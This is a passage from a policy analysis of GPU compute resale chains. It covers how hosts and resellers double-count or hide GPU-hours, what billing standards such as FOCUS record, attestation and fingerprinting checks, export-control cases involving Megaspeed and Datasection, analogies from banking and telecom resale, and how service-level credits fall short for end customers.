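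Companies in the same chain can still count different hours. Spheron's *Pay As You Go* offers GPUs by the minute but sets a minimum runtime of 20 minutes, or 60 for one AMD configuration. Suppose a reseller charged a 20-minute minimum while its host billed by the second. A customer that ran 1,000 five-minute jobs, each on eight GPUs, would hold them for 667 GPU-hours and pay for 2,667. If the reseller rented the same GPUs to someone else after each job, its bills could add up to more hours than the machines could supply, even though nobody had lied. A usage report for an authority should therefore list the hours held separately from the hours billed.

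Reservations add hours to the bill in which nobody runs anything. AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* gives the example of a customer that reserves 20 ordinary servers, runs 15, and pays for 15 active servers and 5 unused ones. AWS's detailed cost report has separate lines for the total reserved, the used part and the unused part, so adding all three would give 40 servers instead of 20. A machine counts as used once the customer starts it, even if its GPUs sit idle all day.

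Suppliers also start billing at different points. AWS starts billing for a future-dated reservation when it delivers the capacity. Rafay, which sells software to GPU clouds, describes a system in *Flexible GPU Billing Models for Modern Cloud Providers* that starts billing when the cloud accepts the reservation. If the host in the 512-GPU chain billed from acceptance and handed over the machines three days later, its invoice would include 36,864 GPU-hours that nobody could have used.

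Hardware readings become less reliable when a supplier splits one GPU among several customers. NVIDIA's software can report, once a second, how much of a physical GPU each virtual GPU is using. But in the examples in NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the utilization field reads "N/A" for a GPU that uses MIG, a feature that divides the hardware into fixed partitions. NVIDIA's *On Windows hypervisors, vGPU utilization is reported as 0%* describes a fault that affects virtual GPUs in active use, and another known issue that NVIDIA lists makes idle A100s appear 100% busy. According to Broadcom's *GPU compute utilization and Memory utilization metrics are incorrect*, a host's readings show the memory assigned to a virtual GPU, not how much of it the customer's work needs. A supplier would do better to charge for the size of the slice and the time the customer held it than for measured use.

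### What the host loses on whole machines

Large AI customers usually want whole GPUs. A host can provide these through pass-through, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. The host's software can then no longer monitor that GPU, and Nvidia's standard monitoring command does not list it. Only someone inside the customer's virtual machine can take the readings. A host that rents out bare machines is in much the same position.

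The host still has the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works whatever software the customer installs. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the controller on Nvidia's own H100 servers reports each GPU's average power. On B200 servers it also reports each GPU's temperature and a running total of the energy it has used. A running total is better evidence because an auditor can subtract the first reading from the last to get the month's energy use. An H100 host has to save power readings all month and could lose or delete some.

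| Reading available to the host | GPU split among virtual machines | Whole GPU passed through | Bare machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and stop of the rental | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utilization | Usually, with gaps | No | No |
| Clock speed and memory errors, from Nvidia's monitoring command | Yes | No | No |
| Power, from the management controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host keeps control of it |

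A host could ask its customers to run monitoring software. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that runs inside a machine and collects GPU serial numbers, clock speeds, memory use and error counts. But a customer with full control of a bare machine could remove the agent or change its output.

The GPU's hardware counters measure utilization better than the sampled, whole-number percentage that Nvidia's standard command gives. In four weeks of production use on 208 H100s, utilization from the counters followed power draw more closely (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*). Using the counters would improve an honest operator's FLOP estimate but do little to prevent a dishonest one from misreporting, because current GPUs have no tamper-evident usage log (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry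 on GPUs for AI Governance*). Whoever has full control of the machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. That may be the host on a virtual machine, and it is usually the customer on a bare machine.

### Reconciling the 512-GPU chain

Suppose the reseller's two smaller customers each take 128 GPUs for only part of the month, one for 20 days and the other for about 13.

| Record | GPU-hours |
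|---|---|
| Host's allocation to the reseller | 368,640 |
| Largest customer: 256 GPUs for 720 hours | 184,320 |
| Second customer: 128 GPUs for 480 hours | 61,440 |
| Third customer: 128 GPUs for 312.5 hours | 40,000 |
| Total the reseller billed | 285,760 |
| Difference | 82,880 |

The difference, 82,880 GPU-hours, is 22.5% of the host's allocation. The reseller probably could not sell those hours and still had to pay the host for them. But they equal 115 GPUs for the whole month, which at 34% utilization could do about 10²³ operations, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. An authority would want to know whether the machines were idle or the reseller had a fourth customer.

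Power readings can help. If the third customer left after 13 days and nobody replaced it, its 128 GPUs should have drawn little power for the rest of the month. One sample reading in Nvidia's documentation shows an H100 drawing 63 watts against a limit of 700. A host that saw those GPUs drawing several hundred watts each would have good reason to question the reseller. But the reseller could answer that it was running its own tests, and the power readings could not disprove that.

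Unsold time also lets a reseller overcharge without its total exceeding the host's. It could bill the third customer for 60,000 GPU-hours instead of 40,000, and its total would still be well below the host's 368,640. The third customer could detect this from its own start and stop times, but the host could not. If the reseller had sold every hour, any overcharge would push its total above the host's.

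An authority that added the host's report to the reseller's would count the resold hours twice, as a shared auditing platform would. It would get 368,640 + 285,760 = 654,400 GPU-hours, when only 368,640 existed. If it used only the reseller's report, it would miss the unsold hours.

Both companies could avoid this by giving every allocation an ID and recording the ID of the allocation it came from:

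| Filed by | Allocation | GPU-hours | Allocation ID | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | To the reseller | 368,640 | H1 | (none) |
| Reseller | To the largest customer | 184,320 | R1 | H1 |
| Reseller | To the second customer | 61,440 | R2 | H1 |
| Reseller | To the third customer | 40,000 | R3 | H1 |

The authority finds the total supply by adding only the records that did not come from another allocation. It finds the users by looking for allocations that nobody divided further. Whatever is left of H1 is unsold. The same rule works for longer chains. If the largest customer sublets some of its GPUs, it files new records that came from R1.

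AWS already lets its own customers match payments to usage. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, a customer pays up front for a block of GPUs, and the same reservation ID appears on the payment and the later usage lines, even if they fall in different months. In a resale chain, the reseller would have to pass along the host's ID, which could be a random number so that it wouldn't reveal the host to the customer.

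Allocation IDs would not show whether a reseller had sold the same GPU to two customers at once, because the extra hours might not exceed the hours it left unsold. To detect double-selling, each record also needs the GPU's serial number and the start and stop times, plus a slice number if the supplier splits the GPU. Two records for the same whole GPU at the same time would then show that it was sold twice. If a GPU fails and the host replaces it, the host should close the old record and open a new one.

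### FOCUS, an open billing standard

The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS), a Linux Foundation project supported by the FinOps Foundation, gives suppliers a common format for billing data. FOCUS's *Participating Entity Identification* lists four fields that matter for resale. The service provider sells the service, the invoice issuer sends the invoice, the host provider supplies the underlying infrastructure, and the data generator produces the dataset. The first three are columns in the billing data, and the data generator appears in the dataset's metadata.

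FOCUS's *Examples* sets out how to fill in these fields for about two dozen kinds of purchase. None of them is the resale of raw GPU capacity, but several come close:

| Purchase | Service provider | Invoice issuer | Host provider | Data generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from a cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud |
| From a cloud, on machines that a third party operates | Cloud | Cloud | Third party | Cloud |
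| From a managed service provider that reveals the host | Managed service provider | Managed service provider | Cloud | Managed service provider |
| From a managed service provider that does not reveal the host | Managed service provider | Managed service provider | Managed service provider | Managed service provider |
| Usage of a marketplace seller's product, on another cloud that the seller reveals | Marketplace seller | Cloud that runs the marketplace | Cloud | Marketplace seller |

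The reseller in the example is most like the managed service provider. If it reveals the host, the customer sees two different names. If it doesn't, all four fields contain the reseller's name, as they would if the reseller owned the data center.

The *Host Provider Name* field in the FOCUS standard must contain the host's name if the customer chose the host or the service provider discloses it. In all other cases it must contain the service provider's name. Suppliers may leave it blank only when there is no infrastructure or when they cannot determine the host, for example on a tax line. A reseller can therefore follow the standard and still appear to run its own machines. Allowing a value such as "not disclosed" would be better, because it would tell the customer that there is a separate host while keeping the host's name private.

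FOCUS also has only one field for the host and none for companies in between. If a hyperscaler rents from a smaller host and sells to a reseller, the customer's record has no obvious place for the hyperscaler.

FOCUS's *Analyze cost by participating entities* suggests using these fields to identify resellers' margins. Its sample query adds up what a customer paid through each combination of companies. The totals show how much money went through a reseller but not how much the reseller kept, because the amount the reseller paid the host is in the reseller's own billing data.

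FOCUS 1.3 requires suppliers to timestamp their datasets and flag whether they are complete, according to APMdigest's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3*. This would help with the reconciliation, since comparing a host's final figures with a reseller's provisional ones produces false gaps. But suppliers set the flag themselves, so a reseller that left out its third customer could still mark its dataset complete. Version 1.3 also added columns showing how a supplier divided a shared cost, so a customer with a quarter of a GPU could see how the supplier calculated the customer's share.

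Version 1.4 of the FOCUS specification (2026) supports checking usage records against invoice lines. When a reseller produces both, this check catches arithmetic mistakes but not inflated meter readings. The FinOps Foundation also offers certification at two levels, which suppliers choose for themselves, to test whether the data follow the specification.

Few suppliers of GPU capacity use the standard. FOCUS lists 13 providers that support it. Vercel and Databricks support version 1.3, and no provider on the list supports 1.4. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Grafana, Redis and Nebius support version 1.2, while Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and OVHcloud support 1.0. Nebius is the only GPU specialist on the list, and there are no resellers. Version 1.3 introduced the host provider column, so the versions that the large clouds support do not include it.

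A reseller could start using FOCUS without waiting for them. The format already has a column for a capacity reservation's ID, and suppliers may add their own columns if the names begin with "x_". An "x_" column for the host's allocation ID would be enough to link a customer's bill to the host's record.

### Checks that do not rely on the supplier

A customer can count how many hours it had its GPUs, but it may not know what it was renting. The supplier could provide a slower chip than the contract specified, or let someone else use the GPU at the same time. Researchers have tried several ways to give customers better evidence.

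*S-FaaS* (2018) is an early design for cloud services that run small programs on demand. The program runs inside an enclave, a part of an Intel processor that protects code and data from the machine's operator. The enclave measures the program's resource use, including memory use over time, and signs the result. The program adds a tag to each measurement so the customer can check that the run was genuine. Without the tag, the operator could run the program repeatedly and charge for the extra runs. Monfared and colleagues note that attacks have since broken Intel's enclaves several times.

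Nvidia's data-center GPUs have a related feature, attestation, that lets a GPU prove its identity. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia fuses a secret into each chip. The GPU combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to create a key, which it uses to sign a report. The customer checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. A reseller could not pass off another company's chip as Nvidia's without breaking this system.

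Attestation establishes that a GPU is genuine and which firmware it runs, but not how long a customer had it. A customer could turn it into a rough meter by requesting a fresh report from every GPU once an hour. For 256 GPUs over 30 days, that would be 184,320 reports, one for each GPU-hour on the bill. The reports would show that the GPUs were present at those moments, but not whether they were present in between. Monfared and colleagues also describe cheap attacks on Nvidia's confidential computing, and Nvidia does not try to prevent advanced physical attacks. The host is in the best position to carry these out because the machines are in its building.

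Many rented GPUs offer customers no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a test for these GPUs that an ordinary customer can run. It measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern depends on the physical chip, so it works as a fingerprint. The customer stores a summary with cryptographic hashes, and someone else can check it later without a GPU.

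The researchers tested five rented GPUs. The fingerprint of an RTX 5090 typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The test also distinguished three generations of data-center chips by their memory layout, which would expose a supplier that charged for a B200 and provided a V100. The researchers placed the B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center by timing network signals from 168 known locations.

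The evidence on swaps between two chips of the same model is weaker. The fingerprint comparison used two different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, and the researchers rely on earlier work for identical models. Replacing one H100 with another would probably not harm the customer, but it would matter to an authority tracking serial numbers. The host can also refuse to run the test or delay its network replies. Delays cannot make a distant machine look close, but they can make the location estimate too vague to be useful.

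Monfared and colleagues' method tests whether a GPU is busy. A checker sends the GPU puzzles with fresh random numbers and times the answers. Some puzzles are large matrix multiplications, and others are calculations that the GPU has to do one step at a time. A slow answer suggests that the GPU is also doing other work or has passed the puzzle to a different machine, so a customer could use the test to find out whether someone else was sharing its GPU. But the puzzles take time and power away from the customer's own work, and the researchers present the results as indications, not proof. The test also cannot show how busy the GPU was last month.

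### Bills for resold AI models

Many customers never rent a GPU. They pay a broker by the token to call an AI model, and the broker passes each call to a company that runs the model. These customers' bills are harder to check because they cannot see all of the work they pay for. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a supplier could charge for hidden reasoning tokens that only repeat steps or add filler. It proposes auditing whether the reported number of tokens is reasonable for the question and the answer.

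*Token Inflation* (2026) examined three such audits and concluded that a dishonest provider could construct reports that pass, because the provider controls the evidence. Existing audits can discourage overcharging but cannot guarantee an accurate bill. GPU rental is easier to audit in this respect because customers can see when they gained and lost access to a machine.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a billing trick that also matters for resold GPU-hours. A broker handles two genuine calls, bills the first one twice and leaves out the second. Both receipts on the bill are genuine and the total adds up, so checking each receipt separately reveals nothing wrong.

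In the TokenProv system, the user first signs an authorization that sets a budget and limits on calls. Each time a call passes from one company to the next, both companies sign a record of the handoff. An auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt. If the broker leaves a call out, the provider can submit its own copy of the handoff record, which reveals the missing receipt.

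With signed receipts, TokenProv ran at 94% to 107% of normal throughput across five models, added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request, and rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks. A signed receipt shows who reported the usage but does not prove that the figure is right. To prove that, TokenProv can use protected hardware or cryptographic proofs. The cryptographic proofs are slower, so the provider can postpone them until an audit. In a test with eight calls, postponing them cut the time the protocol took during the calls from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

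The same approach would suit GPU rental, which has far fewer handoffs. The host and the reseller would both sign a record when the 512 GPUs changed hands, and the reseller and each customer would do the same for that customer's share. Each record would contain the GPUs' serial numbers, the start and stop times, and the allocation IDs. If the reseller billed the third customer for 60,000 GPU-hours, that customer could show an auditor the signed record.

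TokenProv can check a call only if somebody submits a record of it. That is reasonable for a billing dispute, because an overcharged customer wants the auditor to see its copy. But a customer trying to avoid export controls could agree with the reseller to sign nothing, and the auditor would find only 82,880 GPU-hours that the reseller described as unsold.

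## Does resale hide who is using the compute?

A reseller could hide a customer by reporting the hours that customer used as unsold, but few suppliers needed to in the cases reported in 2025 and 2026. Until November 2026, most of the industry believed that renting GPUs outside China to a Chinese company was lawful, so the host often knew who its customer was. Officials and investors had to guess. The Singapore company Megaspeed is a harder case because US officials suspect that some of its chips physically went to China.

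### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rented out their computing capacity. Trade records show it has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment since March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. One customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity.

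Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* notes that Washington had allowed such rentals for years. It also cites a report in The Information that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, in 2022, before the US controls began. If that is right, Nvidia knew who the intended customer was. In June 2024 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment to Apex as security, according to corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. A chip seller that searched for claims on its buyer's assets might have found Alibaba without asking Megaspeed.

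The allegation, which nobody has proved, is that servers declared for Southeast Asia were diverted to China. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives the following dates, which the US government has confirmed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US officials inspected the company. The government had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by mid-November 2026. On 23 November, it added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips.

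Singapore's investigation shows how hard it is to follow a chain across borders. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), police found insufficient evidence that Huang had made false declarations about servers, although they warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed. They are still investigating the company and six other people. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so police needed records from both ends of the route. The US server maker Supermicro gave them only "limited cooperation".

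Nvidia's Blackwell chips have always needed a US license for export to China, but some have turned up in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a loan filing that gave the serial number of a 72-GPU rack there. A public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, which would not say who first bought the rack. How it reached Shanghai is unknown. A serial number can confirm what a machine is and where it ended up, but the owners in between remain hidden unless each seller discloses its sales records.

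### Rentals in Southeast Asia and Japan

The other large cases involve computing that Chinese companies used remotely. The customers' names come mostly from newspapers citing unnamed sources.

| Reported end customer | Chain after Nvidia | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aivres (server maker), then Aolani Cloud in Malaysia | 36,000 B200-class GPUs planned |
| INF Tech | Aivres, then an Indonesian company | About 2,300 GPUs |
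| Tencent | Datasection in Japan, then NowNaw Japan | A large share of about 15,000 GPUs |
| Tencent | Oracle | About 100,000 chips, model unknown |

Nvidia knew about the ByteDance plan. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia says it clears every cloud partner before shipping and that such a cluster is legal if it follows the export rules. Aolani had rented H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. It told The Wall Street Journal that it operated about $100 million of hardware, compared with $2.5 billion for the planned cluster, and it is unclear who would pay for the rest. Lawyers cited by Tom's Hardware said that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that builds AI for finance and health, also acted legally.

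Both rentals would exceed the limit in the November 2026 chip rule. At the B200's score of 36,000 TPP, INF Tech's GPUs total about 83 million TPP, seven times the limit, and ByteDance's planned cluster would total 108 times the limit. Under BIS's 50 percent test for remote users, Aolani's rentals may have been less clearly lawful than Nvidia thought.

In the sense used here, only the Datasection case has a reseller between the host and the customer. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) says that it sold computing in Sydney "indirectly", through its partner NowNaw Japan, to one of the world's largest cloud providers. The order is worth $891 million over three years, plus a $74 million setup fee. Datasection withheld the customer's name at the customer's request. The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, identified the customer as Tencent. According to Asianet Newsable,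 Datasection's chief executive told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

But Datasection evidently knew who the customer was. Its notice describes discussions with the customer about a GPU cluster built for that customer alone. The reseller kept the customer's name out of the contract chain, and the confidentiality clause kept it from investors. A certificate from such a reseller might also give little protection. According to the notice, NowNaw Japan had capital of 10 million yen, about $64,000, and one person owned 90% of the company. If it had certified something false about an $891 million order, there might have been very little to recover.

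Datasection later cut its revenue forecast for the year to March 2027 by 89%. The Taiwanese report *美擴大AI管制 日本新雲端龍頭踩雷 台鏈恐受波及*, from UDN, says the company blames delays at three data centers and in other projects. It also mentions talk of a Chinese customer cutting its orders. Datasection's shares halved in four days as the new US rule arrived.

Oracle leased directly to Tencent, without a reseller. The five-year deal was worth about $7 billion and was legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. The Financial Times reported that Oracle canceled it after US officials raised concerns, though Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) could not verify this. If the report is right, officials stopped the largest of these rentals before the November rule existed, because the host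 was an American company and they knew who the customer was. Datasection is not an American company, and officials did not know who its customer was.

### Malaysia's disclosure requirement

Malaysia hosts many of these data centers but had little power to ask about them. In June 2025, its trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled goods and that data centers were free to choose whom they leased to, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship advanced US chips. That rule applies when a server leaves Malaysia, so it does not cover a Chinese company using the server remotely.

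On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. They would also name their operators and hyperscale customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to collect this information throughout a data center's life.

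The requirement is not yet law. The data center bill should reach parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since said it will cover only GPUs under US export controls. His ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers when he was asked, and is still collecting them. An analyst quoted in the same article said that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and that companies that provide only the building may not know who uses the computing.

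Import and power figures would be most useful for finding missing chips. A site that imported 10,000 GPUs but draws only enough power for 1,000 needs an inspection. Power use is too rough a measure to count GPUs, because 1,000 B200s at their rated maximum draw as much as about 1,430 H100s, and real workloads and cooling systems vary. Neither figure would have identified Alibaba or Tencent. Malaysia would need the customer list to do that, and a list limited to hyperscale customers might contain only the reseller.

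### Correspondent banking

Banks faced this question long before cloud providers did. In correspondent banking, one bank holds an account for another, often in a different country, and makes payments for it. A small Estonian bank with no New York branch can offer its customers dollar transfers through a bank in New York, which handles money for people it has never dealt with directly.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, clarified in guidance published in October 2016 that its standards do not require the correspondent to identify each of its client bank's customers. The correspondent has to investigate the client bank itself, including its business, reputation, quality of supervision and controls against money laundering. It also has to monitor the payments and, if one looks suspicious, ask the client bank about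 that payment and the customer behind it.

A stricter standard applies to payable-through accounts, which the client bank's customers can use directly. The correspondent must satisfy itself that the client bank has checked those customers and can hand over the information on request. These accounts are the closer match for GPU resale, since an end customer logs in to the host's machines and runs its own software on them. A host following the FATF's approach would test the reseller's checks and have a right to see any customer's file on request, but would not collect every customer's passport.

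The arrangement has kept many small banks connected to the dollar, but it depends on truthful answers. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, gave false answers when US banks asked about its Estonian branch's customers and controls, and in December 2022 it pleaded guilty to defrauding them. The branch had sent about $160 billion through US banks for customers living outside Estonia. A host that relies on a reseller's answers could be deceived in the same way.

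Banks also responded to the risk by dropping clients that cost more to check than they brought in, which is part of why the number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The FATF wrote its guidance partly to discourage this. GPU suppliers may be doing something similar. After the November rule, Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post, which left independent operators waiting whether or not they had Chinese customers.

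Two differences limit the comparison with correspondent banking. An international transfer normally includes the names of the payer and the recipient, so a bank can screen payments against a sanctions list even when it does not know its client's customers. Network traffic and power readings do not include names, so monitoring them is a weaker substitute for identity checks. Supervisors also examine client banks, but usually not GPU resellers. However, a GPU reseller may have only a few large customers to check, while a correspondent bank may handle millions of payments.

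### Telephone resellers

US telecoms carriers pay part of their revenue into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service in places such as rural areas and schools. If a wholesaler sells a line to a reseller for $60 and the reseller sells it to a household for $100, charging both companies on their full revenue would count the $60 twice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore collects on revenue from end users, so the wholesaler leaves out the $60.

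A telecom wholesaler may have to pay Universal Service Fund contributions on its sales to a reseller unless it reasonably expects that the reseller or another company further down the chain will pay. Under the FCC's instructions, the wholesaler can show this with a certificate that the reseller signs every year. The certificate states that the reseller is buying the service to resell it, and that either the reseller or a company further down the chain contributes to the fund. The wholesaler also checks the FCC's public database to see whether the reseller is listed as a contributor. Resellers too small to owe anything directly must tell their wholesalers, which then treat them as end users and pay contributions on the services sold to them.

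The FCC's system counts each sale once without giving the wholesaler a list of subscribers, and it works through several layers of resale. An authority adding up GPU-hours could copy it almost unchanged. A host would report all the hours it sold except those sold to a registered reseller that had certified it would report them. That would give hosts a reason to get the certificate and resellers a reason to register.

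A reseller certificate would do much less to find a hidden user. A reseller can sign the certificate and then not pay, and the FCC has fined resellers that never registered or contributed. The wholesaler is protected if it reasonably expected the reseller to contribute, and the Universal Service Fund is short until the reseller pays. That delay is tolerable because the FCC can collect the debt later with a penalty, but a government cannot take back a model that a prohibited user has already trained. The FCC can also check a certificate against its own payment records, while a government has no comparable record for checking a certificate that no customer has a Chinese parent.

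### Testing certificates against direct checks

The GPU cases don't show how often resellers' certificates are false. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that suppliers may now need to see their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to. It would help to know what suppliers would find with that access before they rewrite their contracts.

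BIS could take a random sample of resellers that certified they have no covered customers, and have an auditor check who actually uses the GPUs. If the auditor checked 60 resellers and found no false certificates, BIS could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all such certificates were false. Full checks would then be hard to justify except for the largest rentals. Several false certificates among the 60 would be a strong argument for looking past the reseller to its customers.

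A customer with a convincing shell company could fool the auditor too, so the sample would miss it. Officials could test for this by placing orders through companies whose real owners they had hidden. Half the orders would go to resellers whose hosts rely on certificates, and half to resellers whose hosts check end customers directly. If both groups accepted about the same number, the direct checks would add cost and paperwork without catching more disguised customers. The test should also count the legitimate customers each group turned away and measure how long the others waited.

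Some evidence may arrive sooner, as data centers that already supply covered companies apply for licenses before the February deadline. BIS could compare the customers named in those applications with what the same operators told Nvidia before it cleared them. If the operators had already named those customers to Nvidia, as Aolani apparently did with ByteDance, the problem was what the rules allowed. Omissions would be evidence against relying on operators' word, although an operator determined to hide a customer is unlikely to apply for a license.

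## Who protects the customer when a supplier in the chain fails?

An end customer can lose money when a supplier in the resale chain fails, even if it has never dealt with that supplier. The customer's claim is nearly always against the reseller, because a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. Suing the host for negligence seldom helps, since courts in England and most US states rarely award damages for purely financial loss between companies with no contract. Some resellers also prohibit such suits in advance. Revolgy, for example, bars its customers from bringing claims against Google.

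On a marketplace, the customer's protection depends on who sold the capacity. A buyer that finds a host through Nvidia's marketplace contracts with the host and can claim against it directly, but has to release Nvidia from any claim arising from a dispute with the host. Under San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), the marketplace collects the payment and decides on refunds, so the customer has to take any refund dispute to the marketplace.

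### A day's outage

Suppose the customer with 256 H100s loses all of them for one day in 30, which leaves an uptime of 96.7%. The GPU cloud Nebius charges $4.50 an hour for an H100 on demand, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. At that price, the rent is $27,648 for the lost day and $829,440 for all 30 days.

Most suppliers promise a higher figure in a service-level agreement (SLA) and give a credit if they miss it. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) and Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* base the credit on a percentage of the monthly bill, as Nebius' *Service Level for Compute Cloud* did until October 2026. Atlas Cloud's *Service Level Agreement* gives back the GPU-hours lost. NVIDIA (2025) gives back the lost time, rounded up to a day, for its DGX Cloud service. Rescale, which runs a computing platform on other companies' clouds, excludes failures of those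 clouds from its own promise. The table applies each supplier's rules to the same outage and the same $829,440 bill:

| Supplier | Uptime promised | Credit for the lost day |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, one region | 99% | 10% of the bill, $82,944 |
| Google Cloud, single machines | 99.9% | 10% of the bill, $82,944 |
| Nebius, terms before October 2026 | 99.5% | 15% of the bill, $124,416 |
| Atlas Cloud, one region | 99% | 6,144 GPU-hours, worth $27,648 |
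| NVIDIA DGX Cloud | 99% for the service, 95% for capacity | One day on a future order, or nothing |
| Rescale | 99.9% for its own platform | Nothing of its own; the cloud's credit "when feasible" |

Under NVIDIA's terms, a day without machines still leaves 96.7% of the contracted capacity, which meets the 95% target. The customer gets a credit only if the outage also kept the customer from logging in or launching jobs for long enough to miss the 99% target. CoreWeave's figure could be lower for a customer on a long contract, because its terms have a vague sentence about spreading credits over the length of the order.

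Three of these credits are worth more than the day's rent, so SLA credits for a total outage are not trivial, contrary to the usual complaint. They cover much less of the customer's other losses. An interrupted training run loses all progress since its last save. If the customer runs a chatbot that earns $150,000 a day, $82,944 covers a little over half of one day's lost sales. Under all six sets of terms, the credit is the customer's only remedy for a missed uptime target. It is a discount on later service, so a customer that leaves after a bad outage may never use it.

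Replacement capacity can also cost more than the original. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026, when on-demand capacity was sold out. A customer paying that rate that had to rent 256 replacement GPUs for a day at $4.50 per GPU-hour would pay $13,210 extra, if it could find 256 connected GPUs.

### When only some machines fail

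The credits fall short when only some of the GPUs fail. In the first example in this chain, 64 of the customer's 256 GPUs fail for two days. If those servers go offline completely, their uptime is 93.3%, and CoreWeave or Google would credit 25% of the bill for those servers, or $51,840. Atlas Cloud would credit $13,824. But a training job that needs all 256 GPUs leaves the other 192 idle, so the rent wasted on all 256 over the two days is $55,296.

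A single failed server widens the gap. If a server with eight GPUs is down for a day, 10% of its monthly bill is $2,592, while the whole cluster costs $27,648 a day. The customer can limit the loss by restarting the job on the remaining 248 GPUs, if its software allows it.

The credit also depends on what counts as downtime. For CoreWeave and Google, a machine is down when it loses its outside connection or its disk, so a failed GPU in a reachable machine may not count. Nebius used the same kind of definition until its *Service Level of Compute Cloud* took effect in October 2026. It now counts a missing or failed GPU, and the loss of the fast links between GPUs or between servers. This definition suits AI customers much better, but the downtime ends as soon as Nebius tells the customer that the machine can be restarted elsewhere, even if the customer hasn't read the message.

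Customers usually get no compensation for short interruptions. For example, a 99% uptime promise allows 7.2 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. On 14 February 2026, every GPU server at one Lambda data center rebooted at the same time and lost its storage, according to Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026). The servers came back quickly, but customers' jobs had already failed.

### How resale diverts the credit

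When Google or CoreWeave authorizes resale, the "customer" in its SLA is the reseller, so the reseller receives the credit and the end customer gets whatever its own contract provides. Suppose the host charges the reseller $3.50 an hour and the reseller charges its customer $4.50. A host that offers a 10% credit would owe the reseller $64,512 for the day's outage. A reseller that had promised its customer nothing could keep it all. A reseller that had promised 10% of its own price would owe $82,944 and have to cover the remaining $18,432 itself.

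Deadlines can also stop a reseller from passing a customer's claim on to its supplier. CoreWeave requires a claim within 10 days, with server logs, which the reseller may have to get from the end customer. Rescale gives its customers until 30 days after the end of the quarter. A reseller that bought on CoreWeave's terms and sold on Rescale's could receive a valid claim weeks after its own deadline had passed. Under Voltage Park's *Service Level Agreements*, downtime starts only when the customer reports the failure, so any hours the reseller took to forward the report would not count.

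A reseller can fix most of this in its contracts. It can report failures to the host automatically, claim every credit without waiting for its customers, and promise them a credit of at least the same percentage the host gives, applied to the price they pay.

### Slow machines and wrong bills

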